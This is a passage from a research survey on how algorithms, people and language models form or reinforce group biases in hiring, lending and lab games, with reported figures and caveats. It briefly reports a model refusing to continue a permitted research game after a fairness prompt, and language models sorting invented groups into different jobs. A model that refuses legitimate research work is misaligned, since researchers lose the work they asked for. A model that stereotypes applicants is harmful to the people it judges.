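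The records come from a Fortune 500 company in the United States. They cover 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the applications without meeting the applicants and rejected about 95%. The company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two models. The supervised model is a logistic regression, the kind of model that most commercial hiring software appears to use. They trained it on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview, using 106 features that include education, work history, race and gender. The model is a greedy learner because it selects the applicants with the highest predictions. Its predictions are only moderately accurate, since it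 ranks an interviewee who was hired above one who was not 64% of the time.

The UCB model starts with the same predictions and adds a bonus for applicants whose features were unusual among past interviewees. Suppose race were the only feature, and 5% of the 2,617 interviewees were Black and 57% were Asian. Li and colleagues' formula would then give a Black applicant a bonus of about 17 percentage points and an Asian applicant about 3. In practice the bonus depends on all the features, so a white applicant with an unusual career can also get a large one. The average bonus was only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants than for others.

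Both models worked through the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 in rounds of 100. In each round, each model selected as many people as the recruiters had, about six on average. Li and colleagues then added the outcomes for those people to the model's data and refitted it, but they could add an outcome only if the recruiters had also interviewed the person.

The table shows whom each method selected. The last column gives the share of these people the company hired or, for the models, the estimated share it would have hired. The last two models are variations that Li and colleagues also tested.

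| Method | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | – |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |
| UCB model, blind to race and gender | 14.1% | 63.3% | 22.6% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with quotas | 18.6% | 57.7% | 23.7% | About 10% |

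The supervised model more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the UCB model more than doubled it without being given a diversity goal. Both models selected more women than the recruiters (41% and 38%, compared with 34%). Exploration seems to have lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points compared with greedy choice, but both models did far better than the recruiters.

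Li and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, and its main figures match those in their 2024 draft. The first draft had similar results for race but not for gender. According to MIT Sloan's *MIT Study finds design of hiring algorithm impacts quality and diversity* (2020), the supervised model originally selected 50% women. The figures for women therefore seem to depend more on details of the modelling than the figures for race do.

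### Estimating the missing outcomes

The hiring rates are much less certain than the figures for race and gender. Because of selective labels, nobody knows how most of the people the models selected would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

One comparison covers only the 2,275 people whom the recruiters interviewed in 2018 and 2019. Since the recruiters had chosen all of them, Li and colleagues ranked them using another model, trained to predict which applicants recruiters tend to favour. They compared the top half of this ranking with the top half of the UCB model's ranking. The company hired 16.6% of the people only in the UCB model's top half, and 6.3% of those only in the recruiter model's top half. However, the recruiters may already have screened out the weakest applicants, which would make their judgement look less useful than it was.

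The estimates in the table come from reweighting, which extends the comparison to all applicants. As in lending, reweighting assumes that the recruiters knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded features and that every type of applicant had some chance of an interview. The first assumption is plausible here because the recruiters saw only what applicants had submitted online. However, they did know which university an applicant had attended, while the models' data included only its region and ranking.

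Reweighting also relies on a small number of people. The recruiters and the models each selected 5.7% of applicants. If a model's choices were unrelated to the recruiters', its estimate would depend entirely on the about 130 people selected by both.

Li and colleagues tested whether recruiters could spot promising people in ways that the records do not capture. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had this ability, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have been more likely to get a job, but they were not.

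Random assignment also lets researchers study borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of borderline applicants with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low scores. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8% of the high scorers and 6.9% of the low scorers. Both differences favour the UCB model, but each has a margin of error of roughly six points, so they could be due to chance. The evidence that the supervised model disadvantages Black and Hispanic applicants is stronger. They made up 4.5% of its high scorers and 13.9% of its low scorers.

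### Blinding and quotas

The main UCB model uses applicants' race and gender to predict whether the company would hire them and to calculate the bonus. Li and colleagues also tested a version without this information. It selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the main model (14% instead of 24%), but still more than the recruiters did.

When race was removed from the model's inputs, the share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. In the main model, being Asian is a common feature and so reduces an applicant's bonus. Without race, many Asian applicants stood out because of their less common education and work histories. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

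Li and colleagues also tried a supervised model with quotas, which had to select people from each group in proportion to the group's share of applicants. Its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. They attribute this to applying the quotas to each round of 100 applicants, which forced the model to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, however strong the candidates were. The UCB model could select several in rounds with strong candidates and none in other rounds.

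This was not a fair test of quotas, although timing may matter. One place in six is more than the 13% that the quotas were meant to guarantee. The fall in the hiring rate is also too large to be explained by the change in group shares. Compared with the ordinary supervised model, the quotas moved about 17% of the places from one group to another. Even if the company would have hired everybody who lost a place and nobody who gained one, the hiring rate would have fallen only from 32% to about 15%. Either the quotas also changed many choices within groups, or the reweighted estimates are inaccurate. A quota applied over several months would give a better comparison.

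### Treatment and outcomes in discrimination law

Li and colleagues relate these variations to two principles of discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of their demographic group. Disparate outcomes are success rates that differ substantially between groups. European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

The main UCB model conflicts with a ban on disparate treatment, because two applicants with identical careers can get different bonuses based solely on race. It also produces unequal outcomes, as it would have interviewed about 10% of Black and Hispanic applicants, 7% of white applicants and 4% of Asian applicants. Quotas are intended to equalize outcomes by reserving places for each group, but Li and colleagues note that this often leads to legal challenges.

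The blind version does not use race or gender directly, and its interview rates are closer together, at about 6% for Black and Hispanic applicants, 6% for Asian applicants and 4.5% for white applicants. But its inputs still include features closely related to ethnicity, such as whether someone studied in India or China. An employer would need to ask whether the law allows a bonus for such features. The study discusses general principles but not particular statutes or rulings, so it cannot establish that even the blind version is lawful.

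### Limits of the hiring study

The replay gave the models little chance to learn. If only about 130 of the people selected by the UCB model had recorded outcomes, its data grew by about 5% in 16 months. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned. The UCB model kept selecting Black and Hispanic applicants at a similar rate throughout, which Li and colleagues interpret to mean that these applicants did well enough to justify it. But with so few new outcomes, the rate might have stayed high even if the applicants had done badly. In a live system, the model would receive the result of every interview it arranged, so its bonuses would shrink faster.

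Li and colleagues simulated learning with complete feedback by giving every applicant an invented outcome. In one simulation, the chance that the company would hire a Black applicant after an interview rose steadily during 2018 until it reached 100%. The UCB model adapted quickly and ended up selecting almost only Black applicants. The supervised model, which is greedy, adapted much more slowly because it had started out selecting so few Black applicants. It still escaped lock-in, but no real employer would see such a large improvement. In simulations where Black or Hispanic applicants became weaker, the UCB model selected fewer of them but continued to try a small number.

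Using hiring as the measure of quality is another weakness, because the models learn to predict managers' decisions, including any bias in them. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of interviewees in 2018 and 2019, but less than 5% of hires over the whole period. If their share of interviewees was similar in earlier years, their interviews were only about half as likely as average to lead to a hire. The records cannot show whether these applicants were weaker candidates, turned down more offers or faced harsher interviewers.

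Li and colleagues tested two other measures. Models that predict job offers, which don't depend on applicants' own decisions, gave similar results. About 15% of the applicants the UCB version selected were Black or Hispanic, compared with 1% for the supervised version. Job performance would be a more direct measure of quality, but only 180 workers in the comparison had ratings. Those placed higher in the recruiters' ranking were less likely to get the top rating. The main UCB model's scores had no clear relationship with ratings but did predict promotions.

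The results may also not carry over to other employers. All the jobs required a degree, and the sample excludes campus recruitment and temporary posts. Li and colleagues add that one company can benefit from hiring good people its rivals overlook, but the benefit would shrink if all companies used similar algorithms and competed for the same people.

### Loans approved at random

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, collected some of the missing outcomes by approving loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39% of the 39,579 applicants the company accepted in the usual way defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind with payments. The company also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those borrowers defaulted. An earlier paper on the same data, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit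 Scoring* (2019), explains that the randomly approved customers got their loans without any scoring.

Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the people it would have accepted anyway defaulted at the usual rate of 39%, then 73% to 84% of those it would have rejected defaulted. Monedo was therefore broadly right about the people it turned away, although 16% to 27% of them would have repaid. The employer in the earlier worked example, by contrast, gave up on the better group.

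Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test scoring models, not to train them. They found that testing a model only on accepted applicants gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. For an ordinary model, the true figure was about 80%, but estimates based on accepted applicants were typically wrong by 12 percentage points.

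Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, reduced this error to about one point. It uses an existing scoring model to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, draws outcomes at random using those chances, and measures the new model's accuracy on accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats the draw and the measurement many times and averages the results. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept could increase a lender's profit by about 8%. The method doesn't require random loans, but the researchers needed them to confirm that it works on real borrowers.

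Invented outcomes for rejected applicants were less useful for training. The best method lowered the default rate among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. In a separate simulation, training a model on every applicant's true outcome, rather than only on those of accepted applicants, lowered the default rate by about six percentage points. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions lowered it by only about a quarter as much.

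The random loans were expensive relative to their number. They led to about 530 more defaults than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Kozodoi and colleagues use an average loan of $375 in their profit calculations. At that size, the extra defaults would have lost the lender about $200,000 in principal if the borrowers repaid nothing. This figure leaves out any harm to the borrowers who defaulted.

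These comparisons treat borrowers as a single population, so they do not show whether the lender underrated any particular group. The random sample would also be too small to estimate a minority group's default rate precisely. A group that made up 5% of applicants would have about 98 people in the sample, and the margin of error for their default rate would be about nine points. To check its estimate for such a group, a lender would have to approve a larger share of the group's applicants at random.

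### What replays can and cannot show

A replay can show exactly whom a rule would have selected, because every applicant's features are on record. The finding that the two hiring models would have interviewed very different numbers of Black and Hispanic applicants is therefore reliable for this company and period, at least for models updated in this limited way. A replay can only estimate how well those applicants would have done.

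Replays also assume that applicants and interviewers would not react to a change in who gets interviewed. If a company began to interview more people from a neglected group, more members of that group might apply, and interviewers might become better at judging them or might resist the change. Old records don't show these reactions.

Lock-in is particularly difficult to study with past records, but a sample of randomly accepted applicants would allow a better test. Researchers could hide the outcomes and reveal each one only when an algorithm accepted that applicant. They could then see how often a greedy learner gave up on a group that an exploring learner found to be good, and how much the lender or employer would lose by exploring. The sample would need several hundred members of the group, and the lender or employer would have to accept them without knowing how they would do.

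## Laboratory experiments with people, language models and reinforcement-learning agents

In a laboratory, researchers set each group's true success rate themselves, so they know it without needing an employer or lender to accept people at random. They can also change how participants meet the groups and see whether the participants' beliefs change.

### People choosing between equal groups

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, had online participants play a game set in an imaginary town called Toma City. Its residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, so nobody could have had an opinion of them beforehand. In each of 40 rounds, participants picked a person from one of the groups to help them run a small business. Participants earned a point, worth one cent, each time the person they picked helped. In the main version, people from every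 group helped 90% of the time.

Other participants could not choose their partners; the program introduced them to ten people from each group in random order. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a person from each group would help. The researchers measured the spread of each participant's four estimates by calculating the standard deviation. Since the groups were identical, correct estimates would have had a standard deviation of zero.

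In the first experiment, 100 people played these two versions. Those who chose for themselves spent about 22 of the 40 rounds with a single group. Their estimates had an average standard deviation of 18 points, compared with 6.6 for those who met every group equally often. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between participants, was 1.14, which is a large effect.

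A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, found a smaller difference (12.9 against 8.8 points, Cohen's d = 0.43). It gives a better estimate of the effect size because about ten times as many people took part in the same comparison. If the scores are normally distributed, then about 62% of the time someone who chose freely would see bigger differences between the groups than someone who did not.

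In the second experiment, people who chose freely gave average estimates ranging from 84 for one group to 52 for another. The researchers ranked the groups separately for each participant before averaging, which can create a gap by itself. People who met every group equally often also had a gap, from 90 to 68.

The second experiment also tested whether the act of choosing distorts people's judgement. Some participants only watched a replay of another person's choices and results. Their estimates were slightly further apart than those of people who chose (14.3 points against 12.9), so the false beliefs came from the lopsided sample and not from a sense of control. When the researchers kept the choices but shuffled the order of the results, the estimates were a little closer together, at 12.8 points.

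### How early success leads to neglect

In Toma City, a group could be neglected simply because another group did well first, whereas the employer in the earlier worked example gave up on group B because its first workers failed. Bai et al. explain this with a simulated player that uses Thompson sampling and initially treats every success rate as equally likely, so its estimate for each group starts at 50%. If the first person it picks is an Aima who helps, its estimate for the Aimas rises to 67%, and after a second success to 75%. Its estimate for the other groups stays at 50%, although the true figure is 90%.

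After n successes with the Aimas and no experience of the other groups, a player using Thompson sampling picks the Aimas with probability (n + 1)/(n + 4). This probability rises from 25% at the start to 40% after one success, 67% after five and 79% after ten. The player still tries the other groups occasionally, so its estimates would improve in a longer game, but 40 rounds are often too few.

This neglect doesn't reduce the player's expected success, because the groups are equally good. When the researchers set the groups' success rates at 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, participants mostly found the best group and judged most of the groups more accurately. The experiments therefore show that people form false beliefs about equally good groups, but not that they give up on a better one. Smaller differences, such as 85% against 90%, would be a harder test.

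Prejudice made the problem worse. Before the game, some participants read that one group was wealthy and generous. When all the groups were in fact equal, these participants' estimates were even further apart.

The false beliefs also differed between participants, because they depended on whom each participant happened to meet first. One participant might favour the Aimas and another the Wekis, so no group would necessarily do worse across many participants. A group is at a general disadvantage only if decision-makers share their impressions or all learn from the same record, as the firms do in Komiyama and Noda's model.

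### Sorting groups into different kinds of work

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske later turned the game into a hiring task. Participants recommended Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis to the mayor of Toma City for 20 kinds of job. The jobs fell into four categories, depending on whether they had high or low status and whether they required a lot of trust. Doctors have high status and require a lot of trust, lawyers have high status but require little trust, childcare aides have low status but require a lot of trust, and garbage collectors rank low on both.

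Every candidate had a 90% chance of doing well in every job, but participants could apply what they learned in one job to similar ones. If an Aima failed as a doctor, a participant might also avoid Aimas when next hiring a veterinarian, and try a Weki instead. If the Weki succeeded, later jobs of this kind might also go to Wekis. Aimas might then end up mostly in low-status jobs, and an observer could conclude that they were less competent.

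Bai and colleagues recruited 1,310 people for this experiment and its variations. As in the earlier study, a comparison group watched random choices instead of making their own. Participants who chose for themselves sorted the groups into different kinds of work and formed matching stereotypes about how warm and competent each group was. The result held after the researchers controlled for participants' age, gender, race, education and politics.

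Making exploration less risky also reduced the sorting. In one variation, candidates succeeded only 10% of the time, so there was little to lose by trying an unfamiliar group. Trying one looks riskier when a familiar group nearly always succeeds.

Actual bad luck with one group can have a similar effect to good luck with another. Lepage ran an experiment in which people acted as employers and learned about a group's productivity only from the workers they hired. After bad early experiences, they hired fewer people from the group, so underestimates of its productivity were harder to correct than overestimates. The same asymmetry appears in records of real hiring managers.

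### Language models in the same hiring game

A language model can also learn from the results of its own choices without further training if its input includes the record of earlier rounds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with the Toma City hiring game. They revised the paper in July 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

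The prompt described each model as a hiring consultant who would earn bonus points for good recommendations. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given one job opening and chose among four new candidates, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups, identified only by group. It then received feedback on whether the chosen candidate was a good fit. As in the human version, every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

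To measure how strongly a model sorted the groups into different kinds of work, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four categories. It is 0 if they are all in one category, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 2 if they are split equally between all four. The index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, so it runs from 0, when every group works equally often in every category, to 2, when each group works in only one. If two of four groups each work in only one category and the other two each split their jobs equally between two categories, the average entropy is 0.5 and the index is 1.5.

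Assigning jobs at random gives an index of about 0.25 instead of 0, because ten jobs rarely divide evenly between four categories. A group whose ten jobs are split 5, 2, 2 and 1 has an entropy of 1.76, which already adds 0.24. The last column of the table translates the main results into a simpler measure, the share of each group's jobs that would have to be in a single category to give the same index if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

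| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index | Equivalent share of jobs in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Leading models tested, average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

The figure for people comes from 200 participants in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The language models sorted the groups much more strongly than people did, and o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, separated them almost completely.

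The index shows that the models stopped choosing most groups for particular kinds of work, but it can't show whether a group lost out on jobs overall. A model that gave all 40 jobs to the Aimas would score close to 0, because the Aimas' jobs would be spread over all four categories.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the models already associated the invented names with certain jobs by giving each model 400 separate job openings with no history. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23. This is lower than random choice gives in the game, but higher than the roughly 0.02 it would give over 400 assignments, where random variation matters less. Some models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet without reasoning, may therefore have had weak associations from the start, but these are much too small to explain the results of the full game.

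The models showed similar levels of sorting in other settings, where they assigned military conscripts to training camps or refugees to Canadian cities, although these versions awarded no points. When two models played the hiring game as agents using ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

With real groups, the models relied more on existing stereotypes. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had sorting scores between 1.21 and 1.52, similar to their usual level. But each group tended to get the same kind of work in every game, whereas the work given to each invented group varied much more between games. Removing inherited stereotypes from a model, the usual remedy,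 would not stop it from forming new ones from its own results.

### Newer and larger models

Wu and colleagues compared successive models from the same developers, such as three generations of Google's Gemini Flash, and different sizes of the same model, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more.

By contrast, newer models do better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias. BBQ consists of questions about people from different groups, often without enough information to answer them, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Each question is separate, so the test can't detect a bias that builds up over a series of decisions.

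Wu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. If an Aima has succeeded as a janitor, a capable model is more likely to use that result and repeat the choice. A weaker model might choose more or less arbitrarily regardless of the record, which would look fair on this index. The trend therefore doesn't show that older models would be better at hiring, because a model that didn't use its past results would miss any real differences between groups or candidates.

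Newer models were not good at finding real differences either. In another version of the game, each of the four groups was best at one category of job, and the groups' success rates within any category were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in each kind of job. The models named the best group 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. They did no better after 80 rounds, even though the researchers had told them in the instructions the game would be longer.

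This task is difficult for any learner. An agent could use the 80 rounds to try each group five times in each category. If it then picked the group with the most successes, breaking ties at random, it would be right only about 39% of the time. The models did worse than this, so better exploration would have helped, but much of their error came from having so little data.

### Attempts to reduce the sorting

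Most of the changes Wu and colleagues tried had a limited effect, including raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A higher temperature adds little exploration when a model strongly prefers one answer. If the odds in favour of one group are 1,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still about 32 to 1 at a temperature of 2. Like epsilon-greedy exploration, raising the temperature also doesn't direct the model towards the groups it knows least about.

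The benefit of asking models to write out their reasoning before answering depended on the model and the situation. In the version with real groups, asking for reasoning lowered GPT-4o's index from 1.52 to 1.21. But reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard, since o3 reasons by design and had an index of 1.83.

Lowering every candidate's chance of success to 10% reduced the sorting, as it had for people. For Llama 4 Maverick, the index was 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning fell below the level of random choice.

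An employer can't make its jobs harder just to encourage exploration, so the researchers also tested more realistic success rates. They used GPT-4o's estimates of the percentage of the population that could succeed in each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%. With these rates, GPT-4o's index rose to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. Both values were lower than in the original game, but well above what random choice would produce.

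More information about each person helped in the refugee version. The researchers gave every candidate a random age and level of education. Adding age lowered the index by an average of 0.43, education by 0.59 and both by 0.70. Most models then came close to random choice, although Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7. Hair colour and tattoo shape together had less effect, lowering the index by 0.42 (0.25 and 0.44 separately). The models seem to have been influenced more by details that people normally consider relevant to settling in a new city.

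This result is encouraging for hiring, where a system usually has a full application to read. Individual details gave the models other ways to explain a success or failure, so they relied less on the group label. Differences between individuals have the same effect in the theory of greedy choice. But the candidates' details varied at random, whereas in real applications they are often related to group membership. A model could then come to prefer a certain kind of school or work history and still exclude most members of a group.

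Appeals to fairness sometimes helped, but much less than changing the incentives did. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, describing Toma City as a place that values diversity, and telling the model that it values equality and fairness. Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play after the last appeal.

### Paying for variety

The most effective change was a reward for diversity. For each hire, the model earned the usual point for a success plus a bonus of

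1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that category of job)

The first Aima in a category earns a bonus of 1, the second 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups less than random choice would, and less than people offered the same bonus did. Gemini was still an exception.

This bonus resembles the one in the UCB rule, but the UCB bonus only changes how an agent searches for the best candidates. Here the bonus is part of the reward, so a model could earn it by rotating among groups without learning anything about them. The result shows that the models could follow an incentive to spread jobs across groups, but it does not show that they had become better at exploring without the bonus.

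This incentive doesn't reduce the number of successful hires when the groups have equal success rates, but it can lead to worse choices when the rates differ. In the version with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, an agent that knew these rates and always took the larger reward would give the four groups 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the first ten jobs in a category, almost the same split as if the rates were equal. In a separate test where each group was suited to a different kind of work, Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires.

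An employer that wanted only to correct mistakes could use an exploration bonus instead of a diversity reward. The bonus shrinks quickly, so it would interfere less over hundreds of hires. The diversity reward makes more sense if the employer also values variety for its own sake.

### How far the game resembles real hiring

The four groups in the game were equal in size, and each had a candidate in every round. The experiment therefore shows how an agent can come to disfavour a group, but not what happens to a minority. A small group would often have no candidate, so the agent would have fewer chances to try it before settling on another. No one has yet used this game to measure how much worse that would make the problem.

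Feedback in the game was also immediate and accurate. A real employer may need months to find out whether a new worker is any good, and may see only a manager's opinion. Slower feedback would give a model less to generalize from at first. It could also make a false impression last longer by delaying the results that might correct it.

The models started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so their biases varied from game to game. If an employer used one agent with a long memory, its early results could affect all later applicants. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may sort groups more strongly if the trend between generations has continued, or developers may have trained them to explore better.

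### How the names of options affect exploration

An option's name makes no difference to a standard bandit algorithm, but a language model may already associate the name with good or bad results. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how such associations affect exploration in Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Each model repeatedly chose between three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, each option gave the same reward every time, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The options were named with random strings such as "f4tjo5", ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), words with good or bad connotations, or realistic descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The researchers sometimes swapped the names of the best and worst options to make the names misleading.

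The table shows regret in a task that involved recommending clothes to users. A score of 0 means that the model always chose the best option, and a score of 1 means that it always chose the worst.

| Learner | Random strings | Rank names, correct | Rank names, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB algorithm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
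| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

When the options were named with random strings, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as the UCB algorithm. When the names gave the options' correct ranks, Qwen3 and OLMo chose the best option almost immediately, but when the names were swapped, they mostly kept choosing the worst one. OLMo never tried another option, so it had no evidence that "Highest" was the worst. This is the same kind of lock-in as a greedy learner's, but it comes from the model's expectations about a word instead of early results.

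Misleading rank names affected Gemini less. But when the options were realistic kinds of clothing, its regret rose from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on their existing associations with names in more complex tasks. The researchers ran only ten trials per combination, so the exact figures are uncertain.

None of these options were groups of people, so the study doesn't directly measure social bias, but it helps explain why invented group names are a mild test. The name "Tufa" carries few associations, so a model has to try the group to learn anything about it. The name of a real group, university or country may discourage the model from trying that option at all, which leaves it with no results to correct its expectation. Hiding such names could encourage exploration, but it would also remove any useful information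 they contain.

The models also explored much more when the researchers made the average rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the best option was still 25 points ahead of the next. They apparently treated a positive reward as good enough to stop searching, whatever the other options might have given. This could be relevant to Toma City, where a successful hire earned a point and a failure earned nothing. Subtracting points for failures might lead to different choices, although nobody has tested this in the hiring game.

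A warning that the names could be misleading increased exploration only slightly. Adding an instruction to explore increased it much more. Both changes usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, so an employer would need some idea of which was the case.

### Discrimination caused by costly attention

In an earlier experiment, artificial agents discriminated for a different reason. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), trained reinforcement-learning agents to choose partners in a simulated social dilemma. The agents could judge a potential partner by the features that determined how it would behave, or by a more visible characteristic that was only correlated with those features. All the agents relied heavily on the visible characteristic.

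The cause was the difficulty of processing information about individuals. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B are good partners, and a good partner is worth one point. An agent that picks at random from group A earns 0.8 points on average. An agent that studies candidates until it finds a good one earns 1 point minus the effort of studying them, measured in points. Judging by group is therefore better if that effort exceeds 0.2 points. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the effort must exceed 0.4 points.

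The results fit this reasoning. Agents discriminated less when the visible characteristic was more weakly related to good behaviour in the population they trained with. They also discriminated less when they had recurrent neural networks, which can combine information over time and so make it easier to take individual details into account.

These agents could estimate both groups' averages correctly and still treat good members of the worse group, B, unfairly, because they judged them by the group's average. This is statistical discrimination in Phelps's sense. An exploration bonus would make the agents choose group B more often, but they would only confirm that fewer of its members were good partners. To treat the good ones better, the agents would need an easier way to tell them from the group's other members. In Toma City, by contrast, the groups were identical, and ten meetings with each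 brought people's estimates of them much closer together.

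## Observations of hiring managers, advertising systems and public programmes

Researchers don't set each group's true success rate in a working company or government programme, so they have to infer from records whether early bad luck with a group changed later decisions about it. Benson and Lepage (2025) did this in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* for managers at a national retailer, one of the largest employers in the United States.

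### How managers' first hires affected later ones

The retailer's managers choose whom to hire but have little influence over who applies. Candidates fill in a general application, a human-resources representative draws up a shortlist from a common pool, and the department manager interviews candidates and makes the final choice. Benson and Lepage studied 7,615 managers who began hiring for the company between 2009 and 2016, and the 138,323 Black and white workers they hired. About a third of the workers were Black, and 88% of the managers were white.

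Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or was dismissed within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed in the position for at least a year. Bad experiences were about equally common with Black hires (21%) and white hires (19%). They then tested whether managers whose first Black hires left early later hired differently from other managers at the same store.

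After a bad first experience with a Black worker, the share of Black workers among a manager's hires was about 14% lower over the next three rounds of hiring and 5% lower over the three after that. The six rounds took 12 to 15 months on average. Bad first experiences with white workers had no comparable lasting effect, and neither did good first experiences with either group.

In the first round after a bad experience, about 33% of managers hired a Black worker, compared with about 48% of other managers. After 12 rounds, or about two and a half years, the share who had hired at least one more Black worker was still 5 percentage points lower. Most managers eventually hired Black workers again, but half made no more than seven hires during the study, so many had few chances to correct a false impression.

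Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 jobs a year across the company. This estimate is much less certain than the basic pattern, because its standard error is 5.7 percentage points and they assume that managers would otherwise have kept hiring Black workers at their first-round rate.

### Why the effect was slow to fade

Benson and Lepage explain the pattern with a simple rule for how a manager revises an estimate of a group after hiring from it:

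new estimate = old estimate + δ × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a good experience and 0 for a bad one, and δ is how strongly the manager reacts. The estimate for a group doesn't change when the manager hires from another group.

Suppose a manager expects 80% of workers from each group to do well, and each new hire's result moves that estimate 30% of the way toward the result (δ = 0.3). One bad hire lowers the estimate for that worker's group to 56%, and two good ones bring it back up to 78%. Those two hires take about three openings for a group that fills three openings in four. They take eight for a group that fills one in four, or 16 if the manager's lower opinion halves that rate. In *Experience-Based Discrimination*, Lepage (2024) found that negative beliefs persisted in the same way in a laboratory labour market.

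The retailer's records are some evidence that smaller groups recover more slowly. In areas where the Black population was relatively small, a bad first experience lowered the Black share of hires by 46% over the next three rounds and by 42% over the following three. Elsewhere the initial fall was 13%, and it had mostly disappeared by the fourth round. However, the estimates for areas with small Black populations have standard errors of 17 to 19 points, and the overall difference between the two kinds of area is not significant at the 5% level.

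A typical store had four or five hiring managers, so managers could have corrected their impressions by looking at their colleagues' results, but they apparently didn't. After controlling for a manager's own experiences, Benson and Lepage found that other managers' bad experiences with Black workers had almost no effect on that manager's hiring.

### Separating luck from prejudice

Prejudice could produce a similar pattern without any learning. A prejudiced manager might treat Black workers badly, so that they leave early, and also avoid hiring more of them. The manager's attitude would then explain both the early departures and the later hiring decisions.

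Benson and Lepage reasoned that such managers would also be slow to hire their first Black worker. But managers who took longer to do so than expected for their location were no more likely to have a bad first experience. Later Black hiring also fell after departures that a manager could hardly have caused, such as those over company-wide pay and benefits, though by less than after other departures.

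Benson and Lepage also found that when a manager's latest Black hires had left early, the next ones were about 6 percentage points less likely to do so, compared with an average rate of 22%. If the manager's prejudice had driven the earlier hires away, the later ones should have kept leaving early too. Benson and Lepage suggest that managers had raised their standards for Black applicants, so those they still hired were unusually strong.

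That result may be partly a statistical artefact. The calculation effectively compares each hire with the store's average, which includes the manager's own earlier hires. An early departure worsens that average, so the next hire looks better. In an earlier draft, Benson and Lepage (2022) compared hires with the manager's own average, which should make the artefact stronger, and found a relationship between past and present bad experiences that was almost four times as strong.

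Together, the tests make fixed prejudice an unlikely explanation for the change after a bad hire. The managers may still have been prejudiced to begin with, and the tests don't show whether a bad experience changed their beliefs about Black workers or their feelings toward them. Benson and Lepage count both kinds of change as effects of experience.

### What carries over to algorithms

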